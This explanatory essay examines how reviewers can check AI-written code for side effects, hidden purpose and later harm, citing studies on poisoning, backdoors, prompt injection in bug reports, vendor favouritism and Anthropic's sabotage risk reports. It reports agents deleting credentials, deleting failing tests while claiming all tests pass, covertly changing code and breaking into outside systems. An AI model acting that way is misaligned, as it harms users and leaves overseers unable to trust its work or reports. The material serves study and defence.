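# Checking AI-Generated Code and Analyses for Hidden Purpose and Later Effects

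## What a check of a model's work can cover

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code. Such models now write software, data analyses, datasets, mathematical proofs and documents that people keep using. Each of these products is an artefact. People usually decide whether to accept an artefact by testing whether it gives the required output for the inputs that the tests or written requirements cover. An artefact that does so has functional correctness.

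A functionally correct program can still have side effects, a hidden purpose or later effects. Side effects are things the program does besides returning its result, such as writing files, opening network connections or installing other software. A hidden purpose is an aim that the user did not ask for and does not know about, whoever put it there. Later effects appear only after the program is accepted, and they may occur in other systems, in people's decisions or in models that learn from the program.

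Computer security reviewers have long searched programs for backdoors, meaning concealed behaviour that gives someone access or control, but the volume of machine-written code is new. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) cite a public compiler project from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude contributed 3,957 recorded changes and nearly 500,000 lines to the project within a few weeks, and the researchers think it unlikely that all code arriving at that rate gets a thorough human review.

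Coding agents write much of this code. *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a wrapper around a language model that lets it use tools, such as a command line or a test runner, and gives it considerable freedom over which tools to use and when. An agent acts on a real machine while it writes, so its reviewer has to look at both the finished code and what the agent did to the machine.

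### An export script

Suppose a company asks an agent for a script that exports its customer records to a file. The agent delivers 200 lines of code, and the script passes its 12 tests. A reviewer then notices that the script does two things nobody requested. It installs a package (ready-made code from a public collection) whose name no one in the company recognises, and when it runs, it sends a small message to an address outside the company.

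Both could have innocent explanations. The package may be an ordinary library for writing spreadsheets, which the model picked because many programs in its training text use it. The message may be a check for a newer version of the package, or a usage report that the package's developers built in. The message may also be a "job finished" notice that the model copied from a tutorial, including the address. Or the agent may have found the address in the company's own configuration files, because another team pays for a monitoring service that uses it.

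The package and the message may also have harmful explanations. Someone may have published the package to steal data, and the model may have chosen it by mistake or because someone steered it there. The message may carry customer records or a password. The agent may have obeyed instructions that an outsider left in a file it read during the job, or someone may have tampered with the model's training. The choice of package may bring business to the model's maker. Training may even have left the model with an aim of its own that the message serves.

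Some cases don't fit clearly into either group. For example, a routine usage report that includes a customer's email address does harm, although nobody intended it. The 12 tests can pass in all of these cases.

### Five questions

The reviewer of the export script has five different things to find out.

| Question | Applied to the export script |
|---|---|
| Does it work? | Does the file hold the right records in the right format? |
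| Is it well made and secure? | Could an outsider use the script to reach records they should not see, and could a colleague maintain it? |
| What else does it do? | What does the package put on the machine, and what does the message contain? |
| Whose purpose does it serve? | Who gains from this package and this address? |
| What will it cause later? | Where do the exported records end up, and what will depend on the package in a year's time? |

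An artefact can do well on the upper rows and badly further down, and researchers have measured several of these gaps.

The gap between working code and secure code is the easiest to measure, because a second set of tests can reveal it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three programming tasks: fill in a function, write the affected files, or rebuild a whole part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden functional tests checked the program's behaviour, and hidden security tests replayed an actual attack against it while it ran. Six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both sets on only 25.1%. In one example, a document importer handles ordinary archives correctly but lets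 a specially made archive write files outside the intended directory, a fault that no test with ordinary archives would show.

Every task behind the 25.1% figure sits on the site of a known vulnerability, and for the public vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest cases in each language, so the figure doesn't estimate how much everyday code is secure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a higher rate from running the agent Claude Code with the model Sonnet-5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. With a prompt that asked only for working code, 94.2% of attempts worked and 86.7% were both working and secure. Six of the 48 tasks came out insecure in all five sessions, so retrying would not have helped with those. When the prompt also asked for security, the share of secure attempts rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell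 to 88.8%. The gap between how much code works and how much is also secure depends on the tasks, but in both experiments tests of specified behaviour missed real weaknesses.

Checking for side effects requires different evidence, because a test of the output doesn't cover the rest of the machine. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies agents that complete a harmless request but also do something nobody authorised. In one scenario, the user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only surviving copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of four agent products deleted the passwords. A benchmark that checks only whether the rubbish is gone would count those runs as successes.

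Across roughly 7,500 runs, the three products with permissive default settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on product and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for a single model, Sonnet-4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so the permission settings seem to matter at least as much as the model. The prompt's wording also mattered. On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so 17.1% of the time when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. They built every scenario around a trap, so the rates are useful for comparing products and prompts but not for estimating how often such accidents happen in ordinary work.

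*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up on the same behaviour, describes a case closer to the export script. The request was only to move an old database to a new layout, but all four combinations of agent and model leaked the live system's credentials while doing it.

A side effect can also undermine the evidence that the program works. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives a worked example in which an agent fixes a date-handling bug, as asked, and then deletes two failing tests that were not part of the task. It reports that all tests now pass, which is true of the tests that remain, but it doesn't mention the deletion. This is a reason to check whether the export script ever had more than 12 tests.

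It is harder to tell whose purpose an artefact serves, because code that favours someone else's interest may still be good code. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) starts from an incident in which one of the researchers asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, to debug a speech-recognition program built on Dragonfly, a free, open-source tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech service. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same request, fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

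The incident may not be self-dealing, though it looks like it. In the larger study behind it, DeepSeek-V2.5, which a Chinese company makes, used Google's services in 98.6% of its answers to speech-recognition tasks. Another company's model can evidently favour Google, perhaps because so much published code does.

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model chose services from the company it is tied to, across 20 kinds of task where several companies offer comparable services. They then subtracted the rate at which three models with no such ties chose the same company. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant excess, up to 18.8 percentage points when they wrote single pieces of code and up to 39.2 points when they worked as agents on a ten-file project. Popularity alone does not easily explain a difference of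 that size, since it should affect the unaffiliated models too. The results do not show whether anyone at the companies intended this preference, but either way, a user who wanted a neutral choice of supplier did not get one.

The record usually stops when an artefact is accepted, so researchers have to follow code over time to see what it causes later. Liu and colleagues identified 302,600 changes by AI assistants in 6,299 public repositories and ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each change. They found 484,366 new problems. Of those they could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", untidy constructions that make a program harder to maintain, so the total mostly reflects future maintenance work. Some were plain faults, such as one in a camera library from Intel, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number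 with a named constant but never defined the constant. The program failed with an error when it reached that code, and more than three weeks passed before a maintainer repaired it.

Early choices in a project can also shape later ones. Catal and colleagues ran agent projects in which the first file used the affiliated company's messaging service and later files did unrelated jobs, such as translation or document storage. The most persistent model used the same company's services in 90.3% of those later files. Some of that may come from the model applying the same preference to each file, rather than from the first file's influence. Either way, the customer's project ends up tied to one supplier.

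### Why nobody can look up the aim

The reviewer of the export script cannot yet inspect the model to find out why the message is there, because of the way models produce code. A language model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights, which turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next fragment of text. To write the script, the system picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the calculation thousands of times. An agent also runs the result, reads the error messages and continues from there.

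Developers train a network by adjusting its weights, first until it predicts existing text and code well, and then so that its answers score well, for instance by passing tests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and the weights contain no passage that explains the message the way a comment in a human programmer's code might.

Users of commercial models usually never see the weights. The makers have them, but this does not help them much. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers can sometimes trace a particular behaviour to a mechanism inside the network, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives reasons why this is not enough to identify a model's aim. The explanations are often incomplete, because the mechanism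 found may be one of several that together produce the behaviour. The analysis becomes slow and expensive for large models and long tasks. Even when experiments confirm a mechanism, researchers cannot reliably use it to control the behaviour.

People disagree about whether anything inside a model should be called an "aim." Either way, a reviewer has to work from the code, what it does when it runs, and what is known about where it came from.

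### Trust and reliance

People trust some colleagues without being able to read their minds, which raises the question of whether a reviewer could simply trust a good model. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance. We rely on people when we count on their dependable habits, fear or self-interest, whereas trusting them means counting on their good will. Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily routine. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on him. On her account, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you while not expecting that they will.

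She also treats trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with some particular thing. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He has acted in an untrustworthy way "however great his good will", because nobody entrusted him with the walls. An agent that deletes files it was never asked to touch is untrustworthy in much the same way, whether or not it meant harm.

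Later philosophers have objected to treating good will as the mark of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports two of the objections. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel any good will towards us, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The entry also observes that, past some point, the more closely you watch a person, the less you are trusting them. If so, a reviewer who records everything the export script does is relying on it, within limits, and doesn't need to settle whether software can be trusted at all. But this reliance is only as sound as the evidence about how the script usually behaves, and 12 tests provide that evidence for only 12 situations.

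Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. They name three grounds for trust: ability, which is competence in a particular field; benevolence, which is the extent to which the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit to themselves; and integrity, which is adherence to principles you find acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a junior employee might hesitate to confess a mistake to a mentor who is highly skilled and known to be honest but has no particular attachment to the employee. They add that predictability is not enough for trust, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable but not someone to trust with it.

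Tests of the export script provide evidence only about the model's ability at this task, not about whether its choice of package favours the user or somebody else.

Research on programming tools has mostly overlooked these distinctions. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) screened 2,670 papers published in leading software-engineering venues between 2022 and 2024. Of the 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three defined it and one used an established model of trust. They are more critical of papers on AI assistants, several with co-authors from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, that measure trust by how readily programmers adopt a tool or accept its suggestions. A programmer may accept code because of a deadline rather than because they trust it, and acceptance rates don't measure whether the code deserved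 to be accepted.

Baltes and colleagues propose applying the three grounds to AI assistants. Ability means producing correct and suitable code. Benevolence and integrity depend largely on how vendors design the assistant's interactions with users, and on how vendors and regulators handle the training data and safeguards. This makes good will a question about people, who can have it or lack it. But the approach fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of benevolence less well, because that definition sets profit aside and a vendor has a product to sell.

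When a person did the work, a reviewer can also ask them about it. Roychoudhury and colleagues suggest that people trust human-written code partly because its author has a reputation in the organisation and can answer for the work later. But Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it builds, would not have trusted any code he had not written himself.

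Baltes and colleagues use the term "trust laundering" for a team that has little confidence in an AI assistant but accepts its code because the team trusts its own tests and reviews. Such a team can stop asking about the assistant altogether. This is reasonable for faults that the tests can catch. The export script's 12 tests examine the exported file, but none of them checks network activity.

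## Where a hidden purpose could come from

If the message in the export script serves someone other than the user, that purpose could have come from the model's maker, an outsider who tampered with the model's training or weights, or text the agent read during the job, or the model may have learned it in training. The usual explanation, though, is that the model made a mistake and the script has no hidden purpose.

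### The maker of the model

The model's maker has the easiest access to it, and customers see little of what the maker does. The maker selects the training text, decides which answers score well, and usually adds standing instructions to every customer request. If the model runs on the maker's own computers, the maker can also replace it overnight.

Volkswagen did something similar without a language model. Its diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust emissions while they lasted. The company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the resulting allegations in the United States. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of secret tampering with AI models, cites the case as a precedent for what leaders of an AI company might do. Senior executives can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence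 the internal reviews meant to detect misconduct. Engineers who work on training have less authority, but they handle the data and weights every day and attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne consider it "moderately likely", based on their judgement rather than a measurement, that an insider would attempt such an attack.

The commercial preference that Catal and colleagues measured in coding models may reflect the maker's influence. A company could have trained its model to favour affiliated services, or its training data may simply have included more of the company's own documentation.

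The maker's access has also become a legal question in the United States. Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company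 requested a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The argument that won on appeal concerns what Anthropic is able to do, and it would apply to any company that keeps control of a model while customers use it. It is a reason for an organisation to think about which supplier it depends on, but it is not evidence that a particular script contains anything hidden.

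### Outsiders who tamper with training

An outsider has to tamper with the model before the customer receives it. Banerjee and Aarne think the main route is poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Early training uses enormous amounts of public text, so anyone can publish poisoned pages and hope that a developer collects them, but the attacker can't control whether the pages survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Later training uses smaller, mostly private collections that usually only an insider can reach. An insider can work more precisely, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this later data less strictly.

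A backdoor in a model is concealed behaviour that starts on a particular input, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025), a study whose team included Anthropic researchers, found that about 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models were given proportionately more text, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The result is evidence against the common assumption that an attacker would need to supply a certain share of the training text, which would put large models out of reach.

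Banerjee and Aarne take this result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They also cite Bowen and colleagues' study of 24 models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. But the 250-document experiment tested no model larger than 13 billion weights, and it planted only a crude behaviour, which was to produce nonsense when the trigger appeared. It did not measure how many documents an attacker would need for the much more demanding task of making a model write working code with a subtle weakness.

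In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues had already shown that poisoning can affect code. They poisoned models that complete a programmer's half-written lines, and the models began to recommend insecure encryption settings. The researchers could also limit the attack to the code of a chosen project or developer. Those models were tiny by present standards, so the result is evidence that the attack is possible, but not of how well it would work today.

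Developers train models further after the early stage, partly to make them safe. This might remove a backdoor by accident, but a backdoor can also survive it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code if the prompt gave one year and code with security holes if it gave the next. The backdoor remained after the standard safety training of the time.

In that experiment the trigger appeared in plain text in the training data, so a person searching the data could have found it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two later results that make such a search less reassuring. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues used a language model to screen poisoned data. The model failed to remove the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues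 showed that a model can learn both a trigger and the behaviour it activates by generalising from its training examples, even though neither appears in the data.

Outside the laboratory, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections in 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get around the model's safety limits. The researcher acted alone and without inside access, but the text loosened the model's restrictions for people who wanted that, which is very different from making the model work against its users.

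#### Secret loyalties and how to audit for them

Banerjee and Aarne rank the things an attacker might plant by how hard they are to find. A steady political slant is the easiest to find, because it shows whenever an evaluator asks about politics. A backdoor is harder, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger could be an odd phrase, or a sign that the code belongs to a government agency or to a company in a certain country. In the latter case, everyone else would get an export script with nothing hidden in it.

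A secret loyalty would be the hardest hidden purpose to find. A model with one would pursue the attacker's interests across many kinds of work and judge for itself when to act, so there would be no single trigger to discover. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness of their situation, the intelligence and the independence for this, but that models may soon gain them. They add that the same data poisoning that gives today's model a simple bias might give a more capable model a loyalty that it pursues strategically.

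They consider states the most likely attackers because states have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging important technology. They rank terrorist groups lower, and ordinary criminals lower still, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. This ranking covers only attacks on the model itself. A thief who wants a company's customer records can publish a malicious package and wait for an agent to install it, without tampering with training data.

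Banerjee and Aarne propose auditing both the data and the model. Data auditing combines filters for poisoned content with a tamper-resistant record of which data went into training and where it came from. Model auditing first probes the model with many prompts to look for suspicious answers, then searches the weights for malicious patterns. They also want developers to sign each saved version of the weights and compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. This would reveal whether an attacker had swapped the genuine model for a poisoned one. Cruder tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, tends to be noticeable because it leaves visible gaps or makes the model suddenly worse.

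Checksums are the most dependable part of this plan, but they only prove that the weights haven't changed since someone signed them. If the poison was in the data, the developer will sign a poisoned model. Filters have the problem that *Phantom Transfer* exposed, and searching the weights is limited because researchers still can't reliably read a model's aims there. A record of where the data came from can help an investigator even when nobody can recognise the poison by reading the data.

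Banerjee and Aarne call all these methods "significantly underdeveloped". Among other measures, they recommend exercises led by the US government in which security companies try to poison leading models. These exercises would measure how often audits catch a real attempt. Most of the checks require the training data and the weights, so a customer can't carry them out but can ask the maker whether it has.

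### Text the model reads while working

An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, including bug reports, documentation and other people's code. The model receives this text together with the user's request, and it cannot reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only use as information. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can therefore try to direct its work. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

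*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on patches that agents wrote to repair programs. With no attacker present, between 4.3% and 6.0% of the functionally correct patches contained a vulnerability. When an attacker added a suggestion to the description of the problem, the share rose to 40.7%. A reviewer who only ran the tests would have accepted all of these patches. Anybody can file a bug report on many public software projects, so this attacker needs no access to the model, its training or the company's network.

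Some systems also fetch examples from a stored collection of code and show them to the model as a guide. Nong and colleagues cite a study in which one poisoned example in such a collection compromised roughly half of the code the system then generated. The damage presumably depends on how often the system fetches that example, so the figure won't apply to every collection.

A reviewer has a better chance of finding the source here than with poisoned training, because the text that steered the agent is in a file, a web page or a bug report that can be read, provided the team recorded what the agent opened. If the address in the export script also appears in a document that the agent read ten minutes earlier, the reviewer has a strong lead, though the document's author may have meant no harm.

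### Aims the model learned

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can differ from what the developers intended. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to get a passing result by any available means, including deleting the tests that fail. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour departs from its developers' intentions in this way, and they worry that a capable model could come to pursue an unintended aim while hiding it.

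Anthropic defines misalignment more exactly in its August 2026 risk report, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The definition excludes honest mistakes and doesn't require anyone to settle whether the model "wants" something.

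Simulations provide the most direct evidence that such behaviour can end up in an artefact. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran leading models as independent agents in invented high-stakes situations. In some case studies the agents secretly changed code, and in others they mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. Both would be hidden purposes in delivered work. But a handful of invented cases can't show how often this happens in ordinary jobs.

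The real incidents of 2026 look less like a long-term plan and, on Anthropic's diagnosis, more like models overdoing the job they had been given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

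Anthropic hasn't always described the incidents that way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress in a letter that the misconfigured test had caused the incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals, then later retreated from the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. For a reviewer, the more familiar danger is a model that bends the rules to finish a task, which it can do without a hidden purpose.

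### Anthropic's case for a low rating

Since 2025, Anthropic has published assessments of whether its models might sabotage the people who use them. The August 2026 report lists eight pathways to catastrophe. The illustrations in the right-hand column suggest that several of these involve artefacts.

| Pathway | What would carry it |
|---|---|
| Deliberately weak work across safety research | Code and analyses a little worse than the model could produce |
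| Undermining particular safety research | A test or result that comes out wrong |
| Code backdoors that help later misaligned models | Programs with concealed access |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Datasets that the model writes or labels |
| Escaping with its own weights | A copy of the model outside the company |
| Running unauthorised inside the company | A copy of the model that staff don't know about |
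| Undermining research at other AI developers | Work delivered to those developers |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Briefings and analyses |

A misaligned model could plausibly influence its successors through code and data, and would have many chances to do so, because Anthropic already relies on its models for both. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that staff use Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

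Anthropic has nevertheless rated the risk low throughout, though its rating has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic (2025) based this on moderate confidence that the models had no coherent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. In an April update for the model Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August the rating became "low".

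These ratings concern catastrophe. Anthropic's method leaves smaller harms, such as an agent leaking one company's passwords, out of the sum, so the ratings are of little use for judging them.

The August argument divides risk into three kinds. Some misalignment is already known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, which means that it would show across a broad range of tasks. And some may be unknown and context-dependent, which means that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

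expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent

Adding the three products gives the total. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition. He doubts it is useful because nobody knows how to measure the terms. The argument therefore depends on the claims Anthropic uses to fill in the terms.

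Anthropic's most important claim is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. If the claim is right, a model that planned a backdoor would probably reveal the plan somewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that models might be better at concealment than it believes, and that several of its other claims would then fail. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he sees an obvious weakness in the evidence, since a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests.

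Another claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment has probably not gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with experience of earlier models, an examination of how the current ones were trained, an alignment assessment (a set of tests for misaligned behaviour), and experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment on purpose. Section headings in the February 2026 *Risk Report* had already described the difficulty of making subtly or coherently misaligned research models as reassuring. Misalignment that researchers struggle to produce deliberately seems less likely to arise by accident.

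Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Here it relies more on safeguards, such as automatic review of recorded sessions, restricted working environments and review of code changes. It reasons that a model would have to think about sabotage many times before it succeeded, and monitors would catch at least one of those times.

Mowshowitz has two good objections to this part. First, Anthropic failed to notice for some time that about 141,000 test runs had possible access to the open internet, which weakens any argument that assumes the company would have noticed a problem. Anthropic later disclosed that its first search of those records also missed an incident. Second, he disputes the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. He argues that if misalignment that broad has escaped detection,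 the safeguards have probably failed already. When the first factor in the formula is high, the third is therefore likely to be high too, so multiplying separate estimates would understate the risk.

Anthropic acknowledges that the claims, taken at face value, support a rating of "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less certain, and Axios reported that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which includes poisoning by outsiders, as "low" rather than "very low". Mowshowitz observes that this alone would rule out an overall rating better than "low". He agrees with the "low" rating but doubts that listing eight pathways and answering each one protects against a pathway nobody listed.

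### What METR accepted and doubted

METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of these reports. It has generally accepted the ratings more readily than the arguments for them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main doubt was about evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so a clean result is weaker evidence. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. Several of the supporting claims needed further analysis or experiments. The reviewers were more confident in their conclusion because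 the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

That last point is sensible, but it has a limit when applied to artefacts. Weeks of use without trouble are stronger evidence against sabotage that causes problems at once than against a backdoor in code that nobody has yet had reason to use.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning much better than its facts, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

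METR has been more critical of a neighbouring section of the reports, on the danger that models will speed up research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. For the August report, METR had extensive access to data that Anthropic doesn't publish. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This bears on hidden purpose indirectly, because as models do more of the research, they produce more of the code and data used to build later models.

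### Ordinary error

Models write faulty code even without an attacker or a hidden aim. In an experiment Nong and colleagues cite, 4.3% to 6.0% of working patches contained a vulnerability in runs with no adversary. They also cite a finding that one in five complete records of an agent's work contained an insecure action under normal conditions. A reviewer who finds a vulnerability in a patch therefore learns almost nothing about anyone's purpose.

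Repetition doesn't show whether a flaw serves a hidden purpose either, because a model can reliably make the same mistake. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* found that some tasks produced insecure code in every session. An error can even seem to benefit somebody, as when a model copies usage-reporting code from a published program into a script that has no use for it.

Unintended harm can also be serious. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's threat model for focusing on intentional damage, and points to a series of failures at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the harm he saw there was incidental, including damage to a training process that no one had targeted.

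Frequent errors also help an attacker hide. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent in 2028 that plants vulnerabilities no more often than ordinary models produce them by accident. In their scenario, the agent's maker finds out after nine months, when nobody can tell the planted faults from the accidental ones, so every system updated in that time is suspect. If models made fewer ordinary mistakes, an attacker could plant fewer vulnerabilities before the rate looked unusual.

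## Deciding whether to look for hidden purpose, and how far

A reviewer who often can't tell a planted fault from an accidental one may ask whether the difference matters. If only effects matter, the reviewer of the export script can read the message, block it if it does harm, and stop there. If purpose matters too, the reviewer also has to ask what else the same source may have put into the script.

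### Effects and purposes

The case for judging only effects is that a reviewer can observe them, whereas intentions aren't visible in code. Anyone with the right tools can capture the message the code sends and read it. Leaked passwords also harm customers just as much when nobody intended the leak. A rule about effects, such as "No customer data leaves the company", applies whether the source is an address copied from a tutorial, a poisoned model or a thief's package, and the reviewer can enforce it without accusing anyone.

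All this is right about what makes the harm bad, but the reviewer has to accept or reject the script before most of its effects have happened. The reviewer has seen how it behaved in 12 situations and has to guess about the rest, and an idea of the possible purpose improves the guess. If someone wrote the package to steal records, the theft is more likely to happen on the live system than in a test folder with three invented customers. Purpose also affects what the team does after it finds a fault. The team can simply repair an accidental fault, but a planted one is a reason to recheck everything else from the same source.

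The case for considering purpose rests on a difference between accidents and adversaries. Suppose a fault affects a fixed share p of all inputs, and a tester tries n inputs at random. The chance that every test misses the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of escaping 3,000 random tests. A tester who sees 3,000 clean results therefore has good evidence that the program fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. This reasoning assumes that the test inputs resemble those the program will receive later, and that nobody chose which inputs trigger the fault.

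An adversary chooses the conditions that trigger hidden behavior. If a backdoor activates only on one particular eight-byte value, ten million random tests have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering it, because there are about 18 billion billion possible values. The attacker knows the value and can supply it at any time. Volkswagen deceived testers differently, with engine software that reduced emissions whenever a test was under way.

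Random spot checks on finished work have a similar weakness. If 10 of 100,000 changes are harmful and a team inspects 1,000 at random, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of the harmful ones. The same sample would give a good estimate of how often an accidental fault occurs if it affects one change in 20.

Error rates measured without an attacker can also understate the risk. In the patch experiment that Nong and colleagues cite, an attacker's suggestion raised the share of vulnerable patches from about one in 20 to two in five.

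A search for hidden purpose has no natural end. Almost any line of code has both an innocent and a sinister explanation, and a determined sceptic can treat a clean test as the work of a clever opponent. A reviewer can avoid this by imagining an adversary when designing checks, without trying to prove anything about the author. It is useful to ask, "If somebody had put a fault here, where would my tests miss it?" even if nobody has. Some checks work regardless of the author's intent. A script with no network access cannot itself send records anywhere, and a reader can check a formal proof without trusting the person or model that produced it.

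So the two views are compatible. Whether the script is acceptable depends on its effects, and considering its possible purposes helps the reviewer decide where to look for those effects.

### Whether a model can have a purpose

Some people would reject the question of hidden purpose because they think a language model has no wants or plans. On their view, a reviewer who asks what the model was "trying" to do is treating a statistical process as a person. The reviewer might then read a motive into an address that the model copied from a tutorial, or become less careful because the model's explanation sounds sincere.

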